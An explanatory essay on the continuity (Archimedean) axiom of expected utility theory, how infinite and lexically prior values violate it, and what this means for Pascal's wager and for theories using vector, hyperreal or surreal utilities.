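# The continuity axiom as an objection to infinite utilities in wager arguments

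## What the continuity axiom says and which values it excludes

The continuity axiom, also called the Archimedean axiom, is one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory in the 1940s from a few conditions on a person's preferences. Continuity requires, roughly, that no prize be so good that every chance of it, however small, beats a modest sure reward, and no outcome so bad that every risk of it, however small, outweighs a modest gain.

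Philosophers discuss the axiom mostly in connection with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person should bet on God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything finite. The wager weighs values by their probabilities, but the usual justification for doing so includes the continuity axiom, which rules out an infinite reward. How serious a problem this is for the wager, and for later arguments about enormous but finite rewards, depends on exactly which values the axiom excludes.

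### Preferences over gambles and the four axioms

The theory starts from a person's preferences over gambles. A gamble (or lottery) is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a ticket with a 1/4 chance of $100 and a 3/4 chance of nothing. A sure outcome counts as a gamble in which one outcome has probability 1. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be gambles. Write A ≻ B if the person prefers A to B, A ~ B if the person is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B if the person finds A at least as good as B. The axioms are then:

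1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, so that A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
2. Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For any C and any p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
4. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some real number p strictly between 0 and 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

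Authors divide the axioms differently. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) splits independence into a condition about better prizes and one about better chances, and separately lists an assumption that the four-axiom version leaves implicit, that a person evaluates a gamble over gambles by multiplying out the probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that the person always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

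EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u represents a person's preferences, the only functions that also represent them are those of the form a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. On a scale that gives Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4, again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's utility to Cardiff's.

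The proof generalises the example to any finite set of outcomes. It gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For every outcome X in between, continuity guarantees a probability u(X) such that the person is indifferent between X and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(X) and the worst otherwise. The proof uses u(X) as the utility of X. Independence then allows each outcome inside a gamble to be replaced with its equivalent best-or-worst gamble, so any gamble reduces to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the person prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. Without continuity, some outcome might have no indifference probability, and the proof could not assign it a utility. Fishburn, in *Expected utility*, describes a more general version in which any two unequal options serve as the reference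 points and the scale extends above and below them.

Utility in this sense records preferences between gambles. The theorem doesn't justify reading "u(A) = 100" as a measurement of how much good A contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that two people could share every preference over the three holidays and the gambles between them, even if one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is the least bad of three poor options. Continuity likewise constrains what a person prefers and puts no direct limit on how good an outcome can be. A believer who thinks of heaven as endless happiness still satisfies the axiom if there is some chance of heaven so small that the believer would rather have a dollar.

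### Two forms of the axiom

Many textbooks state continuity without mentioning indifference. If A ≻ B ≻ C, they require that there be probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

The axiom requires that some mixture of A and C be better than B and that another be worse. Given the other three axioms, this is equivalent to the seemingly stronger requirement that some mixture be exactly as good as B.

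One direction follows from independence, which implies that, with the prizes fixed, a larger chance of the better prize is always preferable. So if the person is indifferent between B and the mixture at some probability strictly between 0 and 1, any slightly higher probability makes the mixture better than B, and any slightly lower one makes it worse.

For the converse, let p* be the least upper bound of the probabilities of A at which the mixture of A and C is worse than B, and let M be the mixture at p*. If M were worse than B, then A ≻ B ≻ M, so by the axiom some mixture of A and M would also be worse than B. But that mixture would give A a probability above p*, which contradicts the choice of p*. If M were better than B, then M ≻ B ≻ C, so some mixture of M and C would also be better than B while giving A a probability below p*, which is again a contradiction. Therefore M ~ B.

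Statements of the axiom also differ slightly in whether they let p be 0 or 1. Some do, including Bartha's and the one in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), because they also cover cases in which B ties with A or C. When the preferences are strict, allowing these values makes no difference, since p = 1 gives A, which is better than B, and p = 0 gives C, which is worse.

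### From a large prize to an infinite one

If all three utilities are finite, one can calculate the indifference probability directly. Setting p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) equal to u(B) and solving gives

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Let B be a dollar and C nothing, with u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The formula reduces to p = 1/u(A). A prize with utility 100 balances the dollar at a probability of 1/100: a 2% chance of it has expected utility 2 and beats the dollar, while a 0.5% chance has expected utility 0.5 and loses. A prize with utility one trillion balances the dollar at one chance in a trillion. As the prize grows the balancing probability shrinks towards zero, but no finite prize ever takes it all the way there. The calculation also works in reverse, since the only content in the claim that a prize is worth a trillion dollar-sized units is that the person would swap the dollar for a one-in-a-trillion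 chance of it and for nothing slimmer. (The units here are units of utility, which need not track sums of money.)

Now let A be salvation, with the infinite value that Pascal gave it. The person prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, so continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be exactly as good as the dollar. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, ask the reader to imagine a dial that controls the probability of salvation. As the dial turns down from 1, the person prefers the gamble to the dollar at every positive setting, even one in a million, because any positive chance of an infinite reward beats any finite reward. At 0, the person prefers the dollar, because a gamble with no chance of salvation is just nothing. The gamble goes from better than the dollar to worse without ever being equally good, so the preferences violate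 continuity.

The proof uses only the three rankings and the fact that every positive chance of salvation beats the dollar, so it requires no arithmetic with infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* present it this way. Bartha reaches the same result by calculation. With u(A) = ∞, the expected utility p·∞ + (1 − p)·0 is ∞ if p is positive and 0 if p is zero, so it is never 1. In the two-mixture form, some mixture of salvation and nothing is better than the dollar, but no mixture with a positive chance of salvation is worse.

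An infinitely bad outcome violates the other half of the axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If C is such an outcome and A and B are safe options with A ≻ B, then every mixture of A and C is worse than B, however small the chance of C. Many people describe their attitude to death in roughly these terms, saying they would accept no risk of dying for $10. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death. Their choices therefore seem to satisfy continuity, even though they describe them differently.

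### Infinite utility, lexical priority and unbounded utility

Infinite utility is easy to confuse with two neighbouring ideas, lexical priority and unbounded utility. Continuity treats them differently.

A ranking gives one kind of good lexical priority over another if any gain in the higher kind outweighs every possible gain in the lower. Dictionaries order words in a similar way, by first letter, with later letters used only to break ties. One can represent such preferences by giving each outcome a pair of numbers, with the higher good first. Let salvation be (1, 0), a dollar (0, 1) and nothing (0, 0). A gamble with probability p of salvation and otherwise nothing has the expected value (p, 0). If p is positive, the gamble ranks above the dollar because its first number is larger. If p is zero, the first numbers tie and the dollar ranks higher because of its second number. No value of p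 makes the two equally good, so lexical priority violates continuity in the same way as infinite utility, even though every number in the pairs is finite.

Giving salvation the value ∞ still differs from giving it lexical priority, as Bartha's treatment shows. If salvation has the value ∞, a 90% chance of it and a 10% chance of it both have expected utility ∞, so anyone who goes by expected utility must be indifferent between them. By independence, someone who prefers a dollar to nothing should also prefer a fifty-fifty gamble between salvation and a dollar to one between salvation and nothing, but both gambles have expected utility ∞. Using ∞ in the expected utility formula therefore violates independence as well as continuity. Representing lexical priority with pairs of numbers removes these ties. A 90% chance of salvation is worth (0.9, 0) and a 10% chance (0.1, 0), while the two fifty-fifty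 gambles are worth (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Lexical priority gives up continuity but can keep the other three axioms.

Lexical priority conflicts with continuity only when it extends from sure outcomes to chances, so that even an arbitrarily small chance of the higher good takes precedence. A person can hold that salvation is better than any amount of money without violating continuity. Suppose that n dollars have utility n/(n + 1), so that each further dollar adds less and no fortune ever reaches 1, and that salvation has utility 2. Salvation is then better than every fortune when both are certain, but a dollar, with utility 1/2, is exactly as good as a 1/4 chance of salvation with nothing otherwise.

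Unbounded utility is a different matter. On an unbounded scale every outcome has a finite value, but there is no upper limit to those values: for any outcome there might be another with ten times its utility, and so on without end. Pick any three outcomes with A ≻ B ≻ C from such a scale and the formula for p gives an ordinary number strictly between 0 and 1. Hájek and Jackson accordingly note that the axiom is consistent with unbounded utility, and that a very large finite utility for salvation would not violate it either. (Statements of the theorem for a finite set of outcomes can hide this, since a finite list of utilities always has a largest member. Fishburn's version requires only that each gamble have finitely many possible outcomes, and it allows infinitely many outcomes to choose from.)

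Continuity requires that each prize, taken by itself, have some probability low enough to make it not worth a dollar. It does not require one probability low enough for all prizes at once. The axiom therefore excludes a prize with infinite utility, which would beat the dollar at every positive probability, but permits an unbounded scale of finite utilities. On such a scale, some prize beats the dollar at any given positive probability, but no single prize does so at all of them. For example, a prize with utility two trillion beats the dollar at one chance in a trillion, but at one in a trillion trillion a larger prize is needed.

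Whether utility is unbounded is a separate dispute, and Hájek and Jackson list defenders on both sides. Continuity over gambles with finitely many outcomes cannot settle it. The arguments for a bound come chiefly from gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory allows such gambles and derives a person's probabilities along with their utilities. Fishburn notes that this theory implies that utility is bounded.

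## The objection to Pascal's wager and whether rationality requires continuity

### The three premises

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*, the collection of notes that contains the wager, and the relevant passage runs several arguments together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the best known of them from three premises:

1. The table: a person can wager for God or against God, with the utilities below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite.
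2. Positive probability: rationality requires everyone to give God's existence some positive probability p. It can be tiny, but not infinitesimal (smaller than every positive real number).
3. The expectation rule: rationality requires a person to perform the act with the greatest expected utility.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

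To wager for God is to take steps that one hopes will lead to belief. Adding a real number to ∞ gives ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by a positive real number, so the expected utilities are

EU(wager for God) = p·∞ + (1 − p)·f₁ = ∞

EU(wager against God) = p·f₂ + (1 − p)·f₃, which is finite.

The result is the same whether p is a half or one in a billion. By the expectation rule, everyone should wager for God.

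Some readers take f₂ to stand for damnation and replace it with −∞. But Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect, which suggests a finite loss.

Pascal proposed a rule close to the expectation rule. He held that the ratio of a gambler's certain stake to the uncertain gain should equal the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. For a stake f and a prize W won with probability p, this gives f/(W − f) = p/(1 − p), which simplifies to f = pW, the expected value of the bet. Pascal introduced the rule with a player who "stakes a finite certainty to gain a finite uncertainty", then applied it to an infinite gain.

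### McClennen's objection

In 1994 the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that decision theory does not license that last step. In Bartha's reconstruction, the objection runs as follows:

1. A rational person aims to satisfy their preferences as well as possible. Maximising expected utility is not a separate aim.
2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that the two coincide if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
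3. If the preferences violate the axioms, that guarantee lapses, and a gamble may be worth more or less to the person than its expected utility.
4. A person who gives salvation infinite utility, as the table demands, violates the axioms.
5. The theorem therefore gives no support to the expectation rule in the very case where the wager uses it.

Bartha identifies three axioms that fail once a decision table includes ∞. One is continuity, as the example of salvation and the dollar showed. He splits independence into the other two, a condition on better prizes and a condition on better chances. Both fail because gambles on salvation have the same infinite expected utility even when their consolation prizes or their odds of salvation differ.

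All three failures come from the fact that p·∞ = ∞ for every positive p. Pascal cannot simply give this up, because it is also what makes the wager work at any probability of God's existence. (It also gives the same infinite expectation to tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, a problem for the theories in the next section.)

Some of these failures are easier for a defender of the wager to repair than others. Using pairs of numbers as utilities removes the ties, but continuity still fails. A defender can therefore look for better numbers to satisfy the two conditions on prizes and chances, but has to reject or revise continuity.

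On Bartha's strong statement of the objection, the wager is unsound if the table and the expectation rule are not tenable together. McClennen's argument doesn't quite establish that they are untenable together. The two premises don't contradict each other, since the calculation with ∞ gives a definite answer, but they lack a common justification, because the usual reason for accepting the expectation rule assumes preferences that the table excludes. The argument shows that no real-valued expected utility function represents the preferences of a person who values something infinitely, but it doesn't show that infinite value is impossible. Bartha notes that McClennen left room for some other principle to replace the rule. In *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, a review of the volume containing McClennen's essay, Golding (1996) agreed that the wager needs some framework but doubted that it had to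 be the standard one.

### Why long-run averages do not help

A defender might try to justify the expectation rule without the theorem, usually by appealing to the law of large numbers. It says roughly that a gamble's average payoff approaches its expected payoff over many repetitions. Suppose a game costs $1 and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The expected profit is 50 cents, and someone who plays a thousand times will almost certainly finish about $500 ahead. Someone who plays only once, however, will either gain $2 or lose $1.

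Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, argues that the long-run rationale for maximizing expected utility cannot justify the wager, because the wager is a single bet. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the wager raise two further difficulties. First, the strong law of large numbers assumes a finite expectation, so it doesn't cover an infinite reward. A weaker form may allow infinite expectations, but it still describes long runs. Second, the wager's payoffs have infinite variance, so the actual outcome may be far worse than the expectation. The case for following the expectation looks weakest when the chance of salvation is tiny and a person would lose a lot if the wager failed.

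Many ordinary decisions are also single bets, such as whether to have a risky operation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is valuable partly because it covers them. It derives the expectation rule from preferences between individual gambles, without assuming that the gambles are repeated. A one-off choice like the wager therefore depends on the theorem more than a repeated bet does.

Jordan concedes that every axiomatic version of decision theory is controversial, and that it is not surprising if theories designed for finite utilities cannot handle infinite ones. But a Pascalian who abandons the standard theory needs another reason to follow the expectation rule. Jordan thinks such a reason would be so hard to find that the Pascalian should settle for a finite reward.

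### The reply that continuity is optional

The main reply to McClennen is that rationality does not require continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek argued for this in 1997 and gave positive arguments for allowing infinite utilities into decision theory. Roy Sorensen had argued for an "infinite decision theory" in 1994, in the same volume as McClennen's essay. Golding describes Sorensen's chapter as a plea for decision theory to make room for infinite value, though Sorensen was not yet sure how it could. Hájek was not defending the wager, which he thinks is invalid for other reasons.

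The reply has some force. A ranking with lexical priority can satisfy all the other axioms, so if it is irrational, the reason must be something other than a violation of those axioms. It is also not obvious that a rational person's values must all fit on a scale of real numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) presents two options, which are to give up the axiom or to restate it so that probabilities can be infinitesimal. On the restated version, some infinitesimal chance of salvation might balance the dollar even though no ordinary chance does.

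However, rejecting continuity does not restore support for the expectation rule, even though it removes an objection to the wager's decision table. The theorem used to justify the rule assumes continuity, and it does not prove its conclusion without that assumption. The defender still needs a different theorem for preferences that violate continuity.

The wager concludes that every rational person must wager for God, so Pascal also needs to show that rationality requires people to value salvation infinitely, not just that it permits them to. If rationality merely permits violating continuity, someone who gives salvation a large but finite value makes no mistake, and the decision table with an infinite payoff does not describe that person's choice.

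### Refusing to risk death for a dollar

The case against continuity can be made without religion. Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) discusses an example with death as the worst outcome. Let B be a very good life, A a marginally better one, and C an early death. Continuity requires a person with B to risk death for a high enough chance of A, but many people think a reasonable person could refuse at any odds. Larry Temkin's 2001 example replaces death with poverty. B is a very high lifetime income, A is the same income plus one dollar a year, and C is no income.

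The standard answer, as with the dropped $10 bill, is that people take such risks all the time. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the same example with a £5 note, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, add drivers who don't wear a seat belt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this behaviour does not settle whether someone who refuses such risks is unreasonable. We may not even be able to infer much from it about the people who take them, since, as Stefánsson points out, they may never have thought of the danger.

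A better argument for continuity comes from repeated refusals. Suppose a person turns down a dollar each time it comes with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. After a million refusals, the person has given up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing would not be. That may be right, but it defends only isolated refusals, and most everyday risks come in long series.

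### From small losses to catastrophe

Temkin also argued that it is hard to give up continuity only in extreme cases. Annual incomes can be arranged in a sequence that falls from above $1 million to zero, one dollar at a time. Continuity looks harmless between neighbouring incomes, because a good enough chance of one more dollar makes up for a risk of one dollar less. Temkin claimed that continuity in these easy cases leads to continuity in the extreme case, given transitivity and substitution, the principle that replacing a prize in a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble's value unchanged.

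Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof was circular. It gave every outcome and gamble a real-valued utility and took a gamble's utility to be its expected utility, which already implies continuity everywhere. They then supplied a proof without that assumption. A sequence of four outcomes, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, is enough to show how it works. Continuity between neighbours gives probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

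b ~ pa + (1 − p)c and c ~ qb + (1 − q)d.

Substituting the second gamble for c in the first gives

b ~ pa + (1 − p)[qb + (1 − q)d].

So b is exactly as good as a gamble that can yield nothing better than a and has a (1 − p)(1 − q) chance of yielding d. The same procedure works for any finite sequence, so it can lead from a comfortable income to destitution.

This is not yet continuity for a, b and d, because b is among the gamble's prizes. Full independence, which is stronger than substitution, establishes continuity by letting us cancel b from both sides. If p and q are both 1/2, the gamble gives a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4 and d with probability 1/4. Cancelling b leaves a and d in the ratio two to one, so b ~ (2/3)a + (1/3)d. In general, given independence and transitivity, continuity between neighbouring outcomes implies continuity for all of them. Stefánsson credits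 this result to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz and to Jensen's *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (2012).

In the income example, suppose that a fifty-fifty gamble between the incomes on either side is always as good as the income between them. A person with $999,999 a year must then accept a one-in-a-million risk of having no income in exchange for an otherwise certain extra dollar. A more cautious person could insist on a smaller risk, but not on zero risk.

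One way to resist the argument is to reject substitution. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz adapt an example from the economist Maurice Allais. A person who values safety may regard a sure $1,000 as equal to a 90% chance of $3,000. If a coin toss must first decide whether there is any prize, the same person may prefer the chance of $3,000, because neither option is safe any longer. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that rejecting substitution helps much. Allais's cases depend on a large gap between the prizes, while one version of their proof substitutes only gambles between neighbouring outcomes. They also give a second proof that extends continuity in easy cases to gambles without using substitution.

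They conclude that the argument goes wrong in the easy cases. Somewhere in the sequence, a satisfactory life gives way to an unsatisfactory one. A person guaranteed a satisfactory life might reasonably refuse any risk of an unsatisfactory one for the sake of a slight improvement, even though the lives on either side of the border differ only slightly. Because the border is vague, no single step looks like a violation of continuity, just as removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The drawback of this position is that a one-dollar difference can matter enormously if it crosses the border, which is easier to accept for lives that differ in kind than for neighbouring incomes.

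### Keeping catastrophe out of the trade-offs

Stefánsson reaches a similar result without assuming independence, which he rejects. His paper concerns decision-makers who, when outcomes are certain, want as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as income or social welfare. One of its examples involves an existential catastrophe, meaning the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Let C be such a catastrophe, B a fantastic future for society, and A the same future except that one person lives an extra minute of happy life. A planner who would never risk C to move from B to A violates continuity. So does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

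Stefánsson replaces independence with a trade-off principle, on which some higher chance of the good prize in a gamble can make up for a slightly worse bad prize. Number the outcomes from O₁, the worst, to Oₙ, the best. Continuity between neighbours makes Oₙ₋₁ exactly as good as some gamble between Oₙ and Oₙ₋₂. The trade-off principle then lets us replace Oₙ₋₂ with Oₙ₋₃ and raise the chance of Oₙ to compensate. Repeating this step until the bad prize is O₁ shows, by transitivity, that Oₙ₋₁ is exactly as good as a gamble between Oₙ and the catastrophe, O₁. A matching principle for improvements in the good prize extends this to full continuity.

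To block the argument, Stefánsson restricts both continuity between neighbours and the downward trade-off principle to outcomes that are not catastrophic. The sequence of substitutions then stops before it reaches the catastrophe. He also considers a compromise, distance continuity, which allows a gamble that risks catastrophe to be exactly as good as a tolerable outcome only if the gamble's good prize is far enough above that outcome. In his example, there are ten outcomes, O₁ to O₁₀, only the worst, O₁, is catastrophic, and the prize must be at least seven places above the tolerable outcome. A person with O₃ would then accept some risk of O₁ for a chance of O₁₀, but none for a chance of O₉.

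These conditions are consistent with one another but jointly inconsistent with independence. Continuity among the tolerable outcomes makes O₉ exactly as good as some gamble between O₁₀ and O₃. Distance continuity makes O₃ exactly as good as some gamble between O₁₀ and O₁. Independence lets us replace O₃ in the first gamble with the second gamble, so O₉ is exactly as good as a gamble between O₁₀ and O₁, which distance continuity forbids. Stefánsson can therefore accept the compromise, but someone who wants to give up only continuity cannot. Some people who refuse to risk catastrophe for small gains may also refuse to risk it for any gain, however large, a view Stefánsson finds too extreme.

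### Whether these arguments reach salvation

The arguments from neighbouring outcomes need a finite sequence of small steps, and there seems to be no such sequence between earthly goods and salvation. Pascal comes close to starting one in the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he imagines a gamble for two lives, then for three, before turning to "an eternity of life and happiness". But adding lives one at a time always leads to another finite number, so a believer can accept continuity for every finite number of lives and still deny it for eternity.

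Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge this way out. If two outcomes differ infinitely in value, any finite sequence between them must contain a step where the value drops infinitely, and continuity in easy cases does not apply to that step. They find it implausible that a sequence of incomes contains such a step. They suggest that lexical priority fits best when the higher good does not come in degrees, and give heaven or hell in the afterlife as one example. The argument therefore applies less readily to salvation than to income.

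Chances of salvation do come in degrees, however. One can go from certain salvation to no chance of it in a million steps, each lowering the probability by one in a million. If salvation has lexical priority, the believer must give up any amount of worldly happiness to avoid even one of these steps, or to raise the chance of salvation from 50% to 50.0001%. This is consistent, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz count it against lexical theories that even the slightest difference in the expected amount of the higher good overrides everything else.

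The examples of death and catastrophe also support a different exception to continuity from the one Pascal needs. They involve an outcome so bad that no chance of a small gain justifies risking it, whereas the wager requires a prize so good that every chance of it, however small, is worth a finite sacrifice. A person who would never risk death for a dollar need not think that any prize is worth pursuing at every probability. The examples would bear more directly on the wager if f₂ were −∞, since wagering against God would then risk an infinite loss. With the finite f₂ that Pascal's text suggests, the case for violating continuity has to rest on the value of salvation.

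## Expected utility theories that drop or weaken continuity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply to a believer who values salvation infinitely, but other theorems derive an expectation rule from weaker assumptions. Such a theorem must do more than allow infinite values if it is to help the wager, because calculating with ∞ does not support Pascal's conclusion even if all three of the wager's premises are granted.

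### Tossing a coin over whether to wager

Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If God exists with probability p, this plan gives a p/2 chance of salvation. Since (p/2)·∞ = ∞, the plan has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright. So does a plan to wager only if a die lands six, or only if a certain lottery ticket wins. The expectation rule doesn't favour wagering outright over these plans, which decision theorists call mixed strategies, so the premises could all be true and the conclusion, that everyone must wager for God, still false.

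Richard Jeffrey pointed out in 1983 that if heaven has infinite utility, a 99% chance of it is no better than a 1% chance, and Antony Duff used the point against Pascal in 1986. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) argues that the objection does not depend on deciding by coin toss. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer should still give some positive probability to ending up a believer, and so should someone who practises devil worship. Every act then has infinite expected utility, so maximizing expected utility cannot favour one over another.

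Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that the coin only postpones the decision. A person who loses the toss faces the same wager as before and has the same reason to toss again. Since the coin will eventually land heads with probability 1, the person may as well wager now. Hájek had claimed that the loser of a toss still has infinite expected utility whatever they do next. Monton disagrees, comparing the toss to a ticket with a 10% chance of $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses. The comparison is right about the plan to toss once, but Hájek's claim also covers whatever the person does afterwards. Monton concedes that the reply does not help if an unbeliever might come to believe without trying, or if someone resolves to believe in fifty years.

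In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties among acts with infinite expected utility by choosing the one with the best chance of the prize. This rule supports Pascal's conclusion, but Bartha considers it ad hoc unless it follows from a general account of preference. Hájek sets two requirements for any repaired version of the wager. Salvation must outweigh every other value at any positive probability that God exists, and a plan with a lower chance of wagering for God must have a lower expected utility. Giving salvation the ordinary utility ∞ meets the first requirement but not the second.

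### Lists of numbers compared in order

The mathematician Melvin Hausner published a suitable theorem in 1954, forty years before McClennen objected that the wager lacked one. In a modern statement by Shakerinava and colleagues, a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if one can assign each outcome a list of d real numbers such that the person always ranks gambles by the dictionary order of their expected lists. Each entry in a gamble's expected list is the probability-weighted average of that entry across the gamble's outcomes. Dictionary order also ranks the pairs that represent lexical priority. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, one number per outcome is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

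For the wager, let salvation be (1, 0), nothing (0, 0), and n units of earthly happiness (0, n). Compare a 10⁻³⁰ chance of salvation, with nothing otherwise, to a certain 10⁵⁰ units of earthly happiness:

10⁻³⁰·(1, 0) + (1 − 10⁻³⁰)·(0, 0) = (10⁻³⁰, 0)

1·(0, 10⁵⁰) = (0, 10⁵⁰)

The gamble ranks higher because 10⁻³⁰ is greater than 0, and the comparison stops before it reaches the 10⁵⁰.

Hausner's lists are less tightly fixed than ordinary utilities. Both can be rescaled and have their zero points moved without changing the ranking, but in Hausner's lists one can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding 500 times the first entry to the second changes salvation from (1, 0) to (1, 500) and leaves the earthly outcomes unchanged, because their first entry is 0. The second number in salvation's list therefore has no meaning on its own.

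Hájek uses the same idea, which he credits to Hausner, in one of his reformulations of the wager. He gives each outcome an earthly and a heavenly value, and compares the heavenly values first although he writes them second. If the heavenly value is written first, as above, the expected list for wagering for God starts with p, the list for the coin toss starts with p/2, and the list for wagering against God starts with 0. This meets both of his requirements. Bartha notes that the rule of maximising expected utility still needs an independent justification when the utilities are pairs. Hausner's theorem supplies one by deriving the rule from the three remaining axioms. Like anyone else, a believer who satisfies those axioms can follow the rule because it always selects the option they prefer.

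### Infinite numbers that behave like finite ones

Another approach keeps a single number for each outcome but takes it from a larger number system. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If H is a positive infinite hyperreal, then H/2 is smaller than H, H + 1 is larger, and 1/H is a positive infinitesimal.

Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for the hyperreals. The proof uses the transfer principle, by which a broad class of true statements about the reals, including the original theorem, remain true when reinterpreted for the hyperreals. Completeness and transitivity are unchanged, and independence now covers mixtures with hyperreal probabilities. Continuity becomes "infinitesimal continuity", which requires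 that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse, but allows the probabilities to be infinitely close to 0 or 1. The theorem also requires the preferences to be definable in a suitably regular way. If salvation has utility H, a dollar 1 and nothing 0, the formula p = 1/u(A) gives 1/H, so a 1/H chance of salvation is exactly as good as the dollar.

These utilities also separate wagering from mixed strategies. Compare wagering outright with a plan that leads to wagering with probability q, using f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the finite utilities in the wager's table. Wagering outright has the higher expected utility, by

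p(1 − q)(H − f₂) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(f₁ − f₃).

If neither p nor 1 − q is infinitesimal, the first term is positive and infinite. The second term is finite, so it cannot reverse the result, however much a person gives up on earth by wagering.

The drawback is that the person must have preferences over gambles with infinitesimal chances, which nobody meets in ordinary life. Herzberg points out that this does not commit anyone to an infinitesimal probability for God's existence. But once a theory allows such probabilities, it is harder to explain why a sceptic may not assign one to God's existence, as Graham Oppy suggested in 1990. Hájek shows that if p is 1/H, the infinite utility and the infinitesimal probability cancel, and the chance of salvation adds only 1 to the expected utility of wagering. Wagering is then the worse choice if it reduces happiness by five units when God does not exist.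 Hájek thinks Pascal anticipated this, since Pascal restricts his argument to cases without "an infinity of chances of loss against that of gain".

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) prove a similar theorem for the surreal numbers. John Conway built these numbers in stages, defining each new one by its place between two sets of earlier ones. They include all the reals, the infinite number ω, and others such as ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω. Chen and Rubio's version of continuity requires that when one option ranks between two others, some surreal probability makes a mixture of those two exactly as good as the middle option. Their proof then follows the usual construction and uses that probability as the middle option's utility. Salvation has utility 1, getting nothing has utility 0, and getting a dollar has an infinitesimal utility such as 1/ω. Multiplying these utilities by ω gives salvation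 a utility of ω and the dollar a utility of 1.

In one of their examples, three fair coins each yield an infinite reward on heads, but on tails they yield 10,000, nothing and −10,000 respectively. All three have the same expected utility if the reward is ∞, but representing it by the surreal number ω gives 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the coins can be ranked. Surreal utilities also give a value to gambles between infinite reward and infinite loss, for which ordinary arithmetic gives the undefined ∞ − ∞. For example, a 90% chance of ω and a 10% chance of −ω has an expected utility of 0.8ω.

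The theorem applies only to problems with finitely many states of the world. This is enough for the wager, but not for games with infinitely many possible outcomes. Chen and Rubio do use an infinite case to explain what an infinitesimal probability might mean. Someone gets a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number and a $10 prize. They would rather have the ticket than not, but would not pay any sum for it, so their probability of winning must be positive but infinitesimal. Chen and Rubio argue that if such probabilities make sense here, they also make sense in problems with finitely many states.

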